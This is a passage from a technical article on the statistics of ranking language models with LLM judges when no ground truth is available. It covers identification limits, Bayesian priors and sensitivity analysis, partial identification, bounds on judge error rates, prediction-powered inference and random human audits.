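*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that tried to avoid assuming that any particular judge is reliable. It takes three models at a time and has each one judge the other two, for example by checking whose answers are closer to its own. If two models vote against the third, the method counts the third as the worst of the three. Repeating this for different triplets produces a full ranking.

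They prove a sufficient condition for the vote to be right. Let the models' accuracies be a₁ > a₂ > a₃, and let m be the largest share of questions on which any two of them give the same wrong answer. The two better models must agree on at least a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the questions, because their mistakes can't cover more than the rest. The worst model can agree with either of them on at most a₃ + m. The better models therefore both vote against it if

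a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m.

With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the condition holds if m is 5% but fails if m is 15%. The condition is sufficient for a correct vote but not necessary. In the paper's illustration, accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% fail the condition even with m = 0, yet the vote is correct.

The condition is very hard to meet on a long leaderboard, because the worst model of every triplet must make more errors than the other two combined. If the best two models have error rates of 2% and 3%, the third must exceed 5%, the fourth 8%, the fifth 13% and so on, which leaves room for only nine models before the error rate passes 100%. The paper's summarization experiments ranked 40 models, and the rankings came close to those based on reference summaries, but the theorem can't explain why. It also doesn't settle which of the best two models is better, because the simpler of the paper's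 two algorithms chooses between them at random.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expected m to be small because a long answer can be wrong in many ways, but shared mistakes can be common on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Two models from different companies in that study were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of those. With m at 0.22 and the better two models at 90% and 78%, the condition would require the third to be below 46%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When mistakes are this similar, more questions only give a more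 exact measure of how often the models agree.

### Intervals that must cover everything

Chen and colleagues show that, with finite samples, a method with valid 95% intervals must nearly always report the whole range if nothing limits the judges' shared errors. This result has a short proof.

The proof uses judges whose verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is good. Their verdicts look the same whether the true pass rate is 0, 1 or anything between. Since either extreme could be the true rate, the method's interval must include 0 in at least 95% of samples and 1 in at least 95%. It can miss each end in at most 5% of samples, so in at least 90% it includes both and covers the whole range from 0 to 1. This holds for any number of answers and judges.

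This holds even if the verdicts came from excellent judges, because useless judges could have produced the same verdicts. Reporting several separate ranges instead of one interval does not help, since their total length must still average at least 0.95. If the evaluator knows that the true pass rate lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the part of the reported set inside those limits must have an average length of at least 0.285, out of a possible 0.3. A method that usually reports a much narrower set must be relying on an assumption about the judges' errors, stated or not.

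## Ranking with priors and sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who has to assume something about the judge's errors can express the assumption as probabilities. In Bayesian statistics, the evaluator starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, chosen before seeing any scores. Combining the prior with the scores gives an updated distribution, the *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

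In the earlier example, candidate F leads candidate G by about 1.07t, where t measures how generous the judge is with partly right answers and is negative for a strict judge. Suppose one evaluator thinks t is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.08, and another thinks the same of the range from −0.08 to 0.04. Both consider all combinations of true shares equally likely. After unlimited scores, the first evaluator puts the probability that F is the better candidate at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. They still disagree because every t in either range fits the scores equally well.

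### A Bayesian model of the leaderboard

Vossler and colleagues put priors on both the judges and the candidates. Their model's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores for given values of the unknowns, rests on the equation γ = Θπ. If judge j gives candidate k the score ℓ a total of Nⱼₖ(ℓ) times, the likelihood is proportional to the product, over all judges, candidates and scores, of

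γⱼₖ(ℓ) raised to the power Nⱼₖ(ℓ), where γⱼₖ = Θⱼₖπₖ.

Θ and π affect the likelihood only through γ. Two explanations that produce the same γ therefore have the same likelihood, and only the priors can favor one over the other.

One part of the prior relaxes strong constancy by letting each judge's confusion matrix differ from candidate to candidate by random amounts, called *random effects*. A parameter ω controls how large these effects tend to be, and a small ω keeps the judge close to strong constancy.

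With random effects, a pass/fail rubric gives a probable order of the candidates rather than a certain one. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and false-pass rate each vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.03, and two candidates have true pass rates near one half. This variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the judged gap, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it. If the evaluator has no prior view about the true gap, a judged gap of 0.03 means the leading candidate has about an 84% chance of being better. With a gap of 0.12, like the one between C and D, the leading candidate is almost certainly better.

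Under the other part, which Vossler and colleagues call a weight-propagation prior, better answers get higher scores. In a simplified version, we start with the judge's score probabilities for wrong answers, move some probability from lower scores to higher ones to get the probabilities for partly right answers, and then shift those in the same way to get the probabilities for complete answers. A parameter β_max controls the prior. The prior restricts judges more than the monotonicity condition does, since that condition concerns only the lowest score. But it doesn't determine the order of F and G, because the generous judge and the strict judge both give better answers higher scores.

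Nobody knows the right values of ω and β_max, so Vossler and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator refits the model with different values and checks how much the ranking and its credible intervals change. If the order of two candidates stays the same when ω is large, that order doesn't depend on the judge treating them almost identically.

### Tests on five benchmarks

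Vossler and colleagues tested the model without human labels on five benchmarks, including MTBench, GPQA, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH. Some of the benchmarks had 19 candidates. The judges were mostly Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

With ω as high as 8, the model's ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the true ranking on three benchmarks, 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro. With 19 candidates, a Spearman correlation of 0.77 corresponds to a typical error of nearly four places, and 0.95 to less than two. So the rankings on three benchmarks depended little on strong constancy, while the one on MMLU Pro was much less reliable.

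They also compared the model's credible intervals with intervals from the bootstrap, a standard method that repeatedly draws questions at random from the benchmark and recalculates the results. The bootstrap measures sampling error but takes the judge's scores at face value. The table gives each method's coverage:

| Benchmark | Bayesian model | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.889 | 0.556 |
| MMLU Pro | 1.000 | 0.474 |
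| Omni-MATH | 0.737 | 0.368 |

The improvement is large on all three, and it is consistent with the idea that ordinary intervals are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the judge. But the figures are rough, because there are only 19 candidates (0.737 means 14 successes and 0.368 means seven) and the successes aren't independent, since the same judges scored every candidate. Coverage can also be raised just by widening the intervals. A method that gave every candidate an interval from first to last place would have perfect coverage but wouldn't help rank them.

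The Omni-MATH result needs extra care because its "true" scores came from language-model judges that had the reference answers. Their task was much easier than judging without the answers, but they could still misread a solution or miss an equivalent form of the right answer. If both kinds of judge made the same mistakes, the model would look more accurate than it was. If only the judges with the reference answers made them, it would look less accurate. The candidates were also close together on Omni-MATH, so the low coverage there may have more than one cause.

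The model can also be overconfident because its likelihood ignores that several judges score the same answer. If two perfect judges scored the same 80 answers, the second would add no information, but the model would count 160 answers, and the part of the interval that reflects sampling error would be about 30% too narrow.

Vossler and colleagues added artificial self-preference on GPQA, which is a weak test of the random effects. Their main experiments left out each judge's scores for its own family, and a model fitted that way would never use the altered verdicts. Random effects matter more when a judge favors candidates outside its family.

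### Stability within one family of priors

Changing β_max made little difference to the rankings, which were mostly correct. Vossler and colleagues attribute this stability to informative data. Yet when they tried two other families of priors on the same scores, the results included a rank correlation of −0.558 on GPQA and the nearly reversed ranking on MMLU Pro (−0.886) that came from label flipping.

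The weight-propagation prior excludes label flipping at every value of β_max, so varying β_max doesn't test that assumption. The two-level theorem also predicts that the ranking will be stable across these values on questions with only right and wrong answers, because under strong constancy, any prior that allows only better-than-chance judges must give the same order once there are enough data. The scores are informative about the ranking here, but only if we assume that the judges are better than chance.

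With three levels, a stable result can be wrong even if the direction is right. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the judge is generous with partly right answers, with t anywhere between zero and some maximum. Raising the maximum from 0.02 to 0.08 changes F's average lead from about 0.01 to 0.04, but F leads with probability 1 every time. An evaluator who assumes a strict judge and varies the maximum the same way finds that G always leads. Both sensitivity analyses show a perfectly stable order, but the two orders are opposite, so one of them is wrong.

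The claim about informative data has some support, at least on MTBench, where the candidates were far apart. The weight-propagation prior may still be reasonable despite the failed families, since evaluators usually have good reason to think that a capable judge prefers right answers. But those families show that stability across values of β_max isn't evidence of robustness to the choice of prior.

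A more useful sensitivity analysis would vary the assumptions that can change the order. With two levels, these are the sign of J and the size of the judge's inconsistencies between candidates. With three or more levels, they also include the relative sizes of the steps in the judge's average score, which a prior might fix without the evaluator noticing. The evaluator should choose the range of priors before seeing which priors match an answer key, because using the key to choose them relies on labels that a new benchmark won't have.

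### Why the prior's influence remains

Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data rule out some of its values but its identified set still contains more than one. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, divide the unknowns in such problems into two parts. The first, φ, is what the data can determine, which for a leaderboard is γ. The second, θ, is what the evaluator wants to know, such as a candidate's true mean. If T is any set of possible values for θ, then

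P(θ in T given the data) = the average of P(θ in T given φ) over the posterior for φ.

More data narrow the posterior for φ but never change P(θ in T given φ), because once φ is fixed, θ has no further effect on the data. Moon and Schorfheide trace this insight to Kadane's 1974 work. They prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior for θ in large samples is approximately the prior distribution of θ given the estimated φ, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The 2021 paper *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* states the same principle for unidentified quantities in general.

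The scores can still change the evaluator's beliefs about the judge, because they rule out some confusion matrices. But once γ is known, more scores don't change those beliefs further. *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2010) describes the end result as a posterior spread over the identified set. The data determine the set, and the prior determines how probability is distributed within it.

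A small example makes the shape visible. Suppose a judge passes every good answer and an unknown share f of the bad ones, and passes 60% of a candidate's answers overall. The true pass rate π could be anything from 0, if the judge passes 60% of bad answers, to 0.60, if it passes none. Here are two priors that both sound neutral:

| Prior | Median for π | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every π from 0 to 0.60 equally likely once the judged rate is known | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
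| Every π and every f equally likely at the start | 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.58 |

The second prior favors high values of π. When most answers are good, a wide range of values for f produces nearly the same judged pass rate, so a judged rate close to 60% is more probable. No amount of data would remove this tilt, which the evaluator never intended. Moon and Schorfheide warn that transforming the unknowns can accidentally create a strong prior over the identified set, as happened here. They recommend that researchers report how sensitive the results are to the prior, even in large samples.

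Small samples can hide how sensitive results are to the prior. Moon and Schorfheide simulated a model of two firms deciding whether to enter a market, where the data don't determine which firm enters when there is room for only one. With 50 observations, three quite different priors about this choice gave fairly similar results, because uncertainty about φ was much larger than the differences between the priors. Similarly, a ranking from a benchmark as short as MTBench could look insensitive to the prior only because the data are too noisy to show the difference.

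### When a credible interval can be trusted

With enough data, both intervals in the example would lie strictly inside the identified set. An ordinary 90% confidence interval must contain π at least 90% of the time for every possible judge, including those that put π at an end of the set. With 1,000 answers, it would run from 0 to about 0.62. Moon and Schorfheide prove the general result that credible intervals can remain inside the identified set, while valid confidence intervals must usually extend beyond the estimated set. When the data identify the answer, as in ordinary problems, the two kinds of interval agree in large samples.

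Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, asks for which true values a credible interval misses its target even with unlimited data. For the first prior in the example, this happens when the judge passes fewer than about 7% of bad answers or more than about 59%. A perfect judge is one such case. The true pass rate would be 0.60 and the interval would stop at 0.57, so it would miss the true rate every time rather than 10% of the time.

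The 90% figure is correct as an average over many problems whose true values follow the prior. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, explain that this holds even when the data don't identify the answer. They imagine a laboratory that studies one problem after another. If the prior matches how the true values vary between problems, 95% of the laboratory's 95% credible intervals contain the truth. If it doesn't, the share can be higher or lower.

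They simulated surveys of 500 people in which some people didn't respond. The prior allowed the log-odds of a "yes" among the people who didn't respond to differ by up to 2 in either direction from the log-odds among those who did. At the limit, if half of the responders said yes, about 88% of the others would have. The simulations then drew the real difference from several ranges and compared three kinds of 95% interval:

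| Real difference in log-odds | Ignoring the difference | Conservative interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2, as in the prior | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| −1 to 3 | 40% | 95% | 84% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| Average length | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The conservative interval is designed to have at least 95% coverage at every difference from −2 to 2. The Bayesian interval is shorter, but its coverage falls to 71% when the real difference is always at the edge of the prior. Both do far better than treating the judge's scores as true.

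A second simulation by Gustafson and Greenland uses the same equation that describes a pass/fail judge scoring two candidates. Researchers want to compare how common some exposure was in two groups of 500 people, but their records of exposure contain errors. The records' sensitivity and specificity are unknown but the same in both groups, as strong constancy requires. The researchers want to estimate the log odds ratio, which measures the difference between the groups and has the same sign as the difference between their true exposure rates. The true sensitivity and specificity vary around a most common value of 0.85.

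| Assumption about sensitivity and specificity | Coverage of 95% interval | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Both equal 1 | 44% | 0.60 |
| Both equal exactly 0.85 | 81% | 2.20 |
| Prior matches reality | 95% | 2.02 |
| Prior too narrow, centered near 0.75 | 95% | 2.32 |
| Prior too narrow, centered near 0.95 | 87% | 1.56 |

Assuming that both equal 0.85 gave no usable interval in 19% of the simulated data sets, because an observed rate fell outside the range that those values allow. The Bayesian intervals were less sensitive to a wrong prior than in the survey example, because the observed rates limit the possible error rates. Underestimating the records' accuracy mainly made the intervals longer, while overestimating it reduced coverage. This suggests that a prior for a leaderboard should allow for the judge being less accurate than expected. However, the low coverage for records assumed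 to be perfect concerns only the size of the difference between the two groups, not their order.

Gustafson and Greenland recommend starting with one broad prior that includes the range of reasonable opinions, then simulating how the interval's coverage changes when reality departs from that prior. They applied this to lung cancer among 4,626 sand workers exposed to silica, whose smoking histories nobody had collected. With a prior for smoking based on other studies, the 95% interval for the relative risk from silica was 1.12 to 1.73, compared with 1.31 to 1.91 when they ignored smoking. Across eight changes to the assumed reality, coverage stayed between 92.0% and 95.2%. The prior came from real smoking data, and the conclusion that silica raised the risk didn't depend on the prior's details, so there is good reason to trust the interval.

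An evaluator can run the same check on a leaderboard. Suppose the prior assumes that a judge's inconsistency adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the judged gap between two models. With unlimited questions and no prior view about the gap, the 95% interval for the gap that a consistent judge would give extends 0.059 to either side of the judged gap. If the real standard deviation is 0.04, the interval contains the right value 86% of the time, and if it is 0.06, only 67% of the time. The calculation shows how often the interval would miss if the prior understated the judge's inconsistency, but it doesn't reveal how inconsistent the judge really is.

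### Using every prior that fits

An evaluator can keep the prior for γ, which the data will eventually override, and consider every possible distribution over the identified set instead of defending one. Giacomini and Kitagawa developed this *robust Bayesian* approach in 2021. *SVARs with breaks* (2024) describes two ways to report the results, the range of posterior means and a robust credible region. With enough data, the robust region covers the whole identified set at its stated rate. For the judge that passes 60% of answers, the evaluator would report that the posterior mean for π could be anything from 0 to 0.60.

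The difference between the ordinary result and the robust one shows how much of the apparent precision came from the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that economists have found this difference to be large in some studies of how shocks affect an economy. It can also be large for rankings. For F and G, an ordinary posterior might give F a 67% probability of ranking above G, while the robust range runs from 0 to 100%. On MTBench, a robust analysis that assumed only strong constancy and monotonicity would leave seven of the ten pairs undecided, however certain the ranking looked under a particular prior.

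Sometimes the evaluator must choose a model anyway. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the robust approach to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the loss compared with the best option. Suppose the evaluator is sure that t lies between −0.04 and 0.08 but has no view about where. The regret from choosing F is then at most 0.04 points of true mean, which happens if the judge is as strict as possible, while the regret from choosing G could be up to 0.09. An evaluator following this rule therefore chooses F, even without being able to say that F is probably better.

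If the evaluator has good evidence that most judges of this kind are slightly generous, a robust analysis ignores it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) treats a prior over the identified set as a way to include such beliefs, but also gives a method for estimating the set when researchers don't want to specify a prior. It is useful for a leaderboard to report both the identified set, which shows the orders that the scores and basic assumptions allow, and the posterior, which adds the evaluator's judgment about which of these orders is most plausible.

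### Assumptions that are already there

Rankings made without explicit priors still depend on evaluators' opinions, so the objection that priors let those opinions in applies to them too. Presenting judge scores as true scores amounts to assuming with complete certainty that the judge is perfect. Claiming that only the order is right still assumes constant errors and, with three or more levels, either equal steps in the judge's average score or candidates whose order doesn't depend on the step sizes. Gustafson and Greenland make the same argument about ordinary confidence intervals in observational studies, which they treat as extreme cases of Bayesian intervals, with priors that put all their probability on a single value.

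Stating the prior lets readers challenge a specific assumption. A reader who thinks a judge's sensitivity varies between candidates by 10 percentage points rather than three can change the number and see which pairs no longer have a clear winner. A leaderboard that reports only averages and bootstrap intervals doesn't allow this. However, a prior on a five-level confusion matrix must cover 20 free probabilities, and few evaluators have thought carefully about all of them. Most will use a convenient default, which may favor one candidate for no good reason.

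A credible interval for a ranking is therefore most trustworthy when the order stays the same under quite different priors, or when the prior comes from measured errors of similar judges on similar tasks. It deserves little trust when the candidates are close, the rubric has several levels, and the prior was chosen for convenience. Vossler and colleagues also fitted their model with human labels for 5% and 10% of the answers, which replaces some of the assumptions about the judge with data.

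## What human labels, known answers and error bounds restore

A prior spreads probability over possible judges that fit the scores equally well, while outside information rules some of them out. A rough limit on how often the judge is wrong takes the least work to get, and human labels for every candidate's own answers take the most.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

Suppose an evaluator is confident that a pass/fail judge passes at least 80% of good answers and fails at least 80% of bad ones, perhaps because people checked its verdicts on a similar task. Write a for the lower limit on sensitivity and b for the lower limit on specificity. Good answers alone earn passes at a rate of at least aπ, so the judged pass rate γ can't be lower than that. Bad answers alone earn fails at a rate of at least b(1 − π), so 1 − γ can't be lower than that. Rearranging the two inequalities gives the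 interval that Chen and colleagues derive:

(γ + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ γ / a,

cut off at 0 and 1. If the judge passes 55% of candidate L's answers and 65% of candidate H's, L's true pass rate lies between 0.44 and 0.69 and H's lies between 0.56 and 0.81. For pass/fail verdicts, no method can narrow these intervals without more information.

The intervals overlap, so either candidate could be better if the judge's error rates can differ between them. L's true share of good answers could be 0.65 if the judge passes 80% of L's good answers and 9% of its bad ones, while H's could be 0.60 if the judge passes 95% of H's good answers and 20% of its bad ones.

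Under strong constancy, however, H is certainly better, because both candidates share one unknown judge. L reaches 0.69 only if the judge passes 80% of good answers and no bad ones, and H is then at 0.81. If the judge passes every good answer and 20% of bad ones, L drops to 0.44 and H to 0.56. The true gap is 0.10 / J, and the limits keep J between 0.6 and 1, so H leads by 0.10 to 0.17. Without the limits, the lead could be anything from 0.10 to 1. The limits also rule out label flipping, because they make a and b add up to more than one.

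An evaluator who doubts constancy can still rank candidates that are far enough apart. If the lower limits on the judge's accuracy on good and bad answers both equal q, two candidates' intervals stop overlapping once their judged scores differ by more than 1 − q. That threshold is 20 percentage points here, and it would be five points if q were 95%.

The same bounds apply to a panel if each answer's score is the share of judges that pass it, and they hold however the judges' errors are related. Suppose two judges both pass 40% of a candidate's answers, disagree on 30% and both fail the rest, so the average score is 0.55. If good answers average at least 0.8 and bad ones at most 0.2, the formula puts the share of good answers between 0.44 and 0.69, as before. Using the whole distribution of scores narrows the interval to 0.50 to 0.67, because it rules out some of those values. For example,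 if only 44% of the answers were good, the bad ones would include most of the disagreements and average at least 0.23, above the 0.2 limit. In an application to toxicity labels from three models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the interval's width by setting separate limits for each model instead of counting votes.

On a three-level rubric, limits on how often the judge is right may not be enough to determine the ranking. For example, the strict and generous judges that disagree about F and G are right equally often at every level. The evaluator would also need to know whether the judge's wrong scores for partly right answers are mostly 1s or mostly 3s.

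### Using limits to steady an estimate

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the judge's error rates to estimate a model's failure rate from few human labels. The data are a small set of answers that both people and the judge have labeled, and a much larger set that only the judge has labeled. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all these labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within the limits.

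The limits come from the same human labels. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labeled failures, the default 75% credible interval would limit its estimated detection rate to between about 0.67 and 0.87. Such an interval misses the right value fairly often, so the method reduces noise but introduces some bias.

Shen and colleagues analyze a simpler version that fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. More data reduces the noise but not the bias these values introduce, so the constraint makes the estimate more accurate when labels are scarce but eventually makes it less accurate. If only 5% of answers are failures, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the detection rate.

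In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the constraint reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Because this error falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to adding about 10% and 43% more labels. The experiments estimated one model's failure rate at a time, so they don't show how much a ranking would improve.

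### Reference answers of known quality

An evaluator can also test the judge on answers whose quality is already known. Suppose the judge scores M *reference sets*, each with known shares of answers at every true level. The evaluator might build them from questions with an answer key, or by planting mistakes in correct solutions. Put the true shares of each set in the columns of a matrix Π, and the judge's score shares for the same sets in the columns of Γ. Since γ = Θπ holds for every set, Γ = ΘΠ, and therefore

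Θ = ΓΠ⁻¹.

The inverse exists if the sets' true score distributions are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted combination of the others. In the simplest design, each set contains answers of a single level. Π is then the identity matrix, and the judge's scores for the sets are its vertices. Mixed sets work too, and the evaluator needs to know only the shares, not which answer has which level. Here are three mixed sets:

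| Reference set | True shares | Judge's shares |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.21 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.29, 0.48, 0.23 |
| Third | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.51 |

Solving for Θ gives the vertices (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). These are the strict judge's vertices, so G is better than F.

Even less information would be enough, namely the true means of three sets of answers. The true mean of any set is v·γ, where γ is the judge's score distribution for the set and v holds the number of points that each score is worth for this judge. The three known means, here 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, give three equations for the three weights in v, which have one solution if the score distributions for the sets are linearly independent. The evaluator can then calculate every candidate's true mean without working out the confusion matrix.

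Mixed sets need more answers for the same precision. The strict and generous judges differ in whether they give partly right answers more 1s than 3s, and here the two shares differ by 0.10. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.036 with 1,000 answers in each mixed set, compared with 0.017 for a single set of 1,000 partly right answers.

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the reference answers as on the candidates' answers, which is hard to guarantee. A planted mistake may be easier to spot than one a model makes naturally. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers, 5% of answers with planted mistakes and 30% of the candidates' own bad answers. It would pass 66% of the answers from a candidate whose true pass rate is 60%, and the correction would change that to 72%. On a pass/fail rubric, the estimates would be wrong but the candidates would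 stay in the right order, provided the judge's error rates are the same for every candidate. With three levels, the order of F and G depends on how the judge scored the reference sets, so even a slight mismatch in error rates could reverse it.

### Estimating error rates from human labels

People can avoid this mismatch by labeling a random sample of the answers the judge scores. If the judge's sensitivity s and specificity t are the same for every candidate, the labels identify both, and the usual correction, (γ + t − 1) / J, then identifies each candidate's true pass rate.

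*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimates of s and t. With unlimited judge scores, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[(1 − π)² t(1 − t) / m₀ + π² s(1 − s) / m₁] / J²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled bad and good answers. Dividing by J² makes the method expensive. Suppose a candidate's true pass rate is 0.6, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and people label 200 random answers. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.047. Simply averaging the 200 human labels gives 0.035, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

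When sensitivity and specificity are equal, they must exceed about 85% before this correction can beat the labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. When the same judge was used to correct the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the right value in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, which is too wide to separate similar models.

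In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use "Oracle Gap" for the statistical power lost when the judge's error rates are unknown. They test whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit, using the judge's verdicts on 10,000 answers and human labels for 100. Suppose the limit is 25%, the test allows a model exactly at the limit to pass 5% of the time, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers. If the evaluator knew these rates exactly, a model with a true failure rate of 24% would pass about half the time. When the rates are estimated from the 100 human labels, their formula gives about 8%. A test on those labels alone also gives about 8%, so the 10,000 verdicts from this judge add almost nothing.

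### Correcting the average directly

The error-rate correction makes poor use of the labels, which also show directly how often the candidate is right. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labeled ones:

estimate of π = γ + average of (human label − judge's verdict).

For candidates V and W, which the judge ranked in the wrong order, the average differences would be 0.08 and −0.005. Adding these to the judged rates of 0.62 and 0.655 gives the true rates, 0.70 and 0.65, and puts V first. The correction requires neither constancy nor monotonicity. As long as people label a random sample of each candidate's answers, their labels identify the true pass rate whatever mistakes the judge makes. The same formula gives the true mean on a rubric with any number of levels.

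*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares this method with two refinements. The power-tuned version starts from the average human label and uses the judge's scores only to the extent that they agree with people. The efficient version replaces each verdict with the share of labeled answers with that verdict that people passed. With the 80% judge and a candidate at 0.6, a pass would count as 0.86 and a fail as 0.27, instead of 1 and 0. For pass/fail verdicts, the two refinements are equally precise in large samples. With 200 labels and unlimited judge scores, the methods compare as follows:

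| Method | Standard error | Labels that would give the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 0.047 | 110 |
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.031 | 240 |
| Power-tuned or efficient version | 0.028 | 310 |

The error-rate correction has one advantage. It can use labeled answers whose mix of quality differs from the candidate's. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 scores a candidate whose true pass rate is 0.50, but only 25% of the labeled answers are good. The judge passes 60% of the candidate's answers. It passes 45% of the labeled answers, which is 20 points too many, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 20 points and reports 0.40 for the candidate. The error-rate correction reports 0.50, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same on both sets of answers.

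Vossler and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference with labels for 5% and 10% of the questions, using answer keys instead of human graders where keys existed. With 5% of GPQA labeled, the ranking had a correlation of 0.773 with the true one, compared with 0.922 from averaging the judges' scores without any labels. The likely reason is the small labeled sample. If a benchmark has 500 questions, 5% is only 25 answers per candidate, and even with a judge that is right 80% of the time, each corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.09. An error that large can change the order of candidates that are a few points apart, while the judges' errors on GPQA seem to have been similar enough across candidates to leave the order mostly intact.

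The labels improved the intervals more. On Omni-MATH, where judges with the reference answers supplied the labels, 89.5% of the intervals for the candidates' ranks contained the true rank, compared with 73.7% for the Bayesian model and 36.8% for the bootstrap without labels. Doubling the labels to 10% didn't change this coverage, and the rank correlation fell from 0.789 to 0.737, a difference well within the noise.

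### Reused calibration and random audits

When the judge's errors differ between candidates, a correction reused for every new model stays biased, no matter how many labels were used to estimate it. In a *random audit*, people instead label a random sample of each candidate's own answers, drawn with known probabilities.

Ameur and colleagues analyze such audits with a method called augmented inverse-probability weighting. It first predicts the human label for every answer from the judge's verdict and other features, such as the length of an agent's trajectory. Write m for the prediction and φ for the probability that people label the answer. An unlabeled answer counts as m, and a labeled one counts as

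m + (human label − m) / φ.

If people label one answer in ten, each labeled answer's prediction error counts ten times, because the answer also represents nine unlabeled ones. The average is therefore unbiased even when the predictions are poor, as long as no prediction uses the answer's own label. The evaluator sets the labeling probability φ, so the average stays unbiased however the judge behaves.

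In the four-agent simulation where the shared correction had an average error of 0.168, two kinds of audit had average errors of 0.023 and 0.021. The audits' 95% intervals contained the true success rate 94% and 95% of the time, respectively.

Correcting each kind of trajectory separately, which worked as well there, needs labels for every kind. In a second simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. They counted a type as covered if it had at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures:

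| Calibration labels | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's trajectories in covered types | 20.9% | 42.1% | 64.3% | 80.5% |
| Average error of the correction by type | 0.188 | 0.158 | 0.119 | 0.077 |

An audit of 12% of the agent's own trajectories had an average error of 0.018 to 0.020 throughout. The paper doesn't give the number of trajectories behind that 12%, so the simulation doesn't show which approach used fewer labels. In another comparison, the average error of three judges without labels rose to 0.034 as their mistakes became more closely related, while the error of a 10% audit stayed below 0.01. All these results come from simulations, and Ameur and colleagues say tests with live judges are still needed.

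Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for auditors checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after each of 3,000 trajectories, it contained the true rate at every check in only about 54% of simulated audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%.

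The main drawback of audits is that every new candidate needs new labels. If two candidates have true rates near 0.6 that differ by 0.05, getting an interval for the gap that just excludes zero takes about 480 labels per candidate with the 80% judge and the power-tuned method. Without the judge, it would take about 740.

Labels also have to measure what the evaluator cares about. If people and the judge both reward length, an audit will count longer answers as better, and they may be. Xu and colleagues tried removing the effect of length on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. The share of the best two answers that their method found fell from 0.58 to 0.52, because the reference rankings favored detail. The correction also worsened results on SummEval, where people had given longer summaries higher scores. Comparing versions of the same answer that differ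 in length can measure how much a judge favors length, but someone still has to decide whether that preference is a mistake.

### How many labels a judge can save

With unlimited judge scores, the power-tuned method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.35, so 200 labels combined with judge scores give an estimate as precise as about 310 labels alone.

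*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The reductions in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

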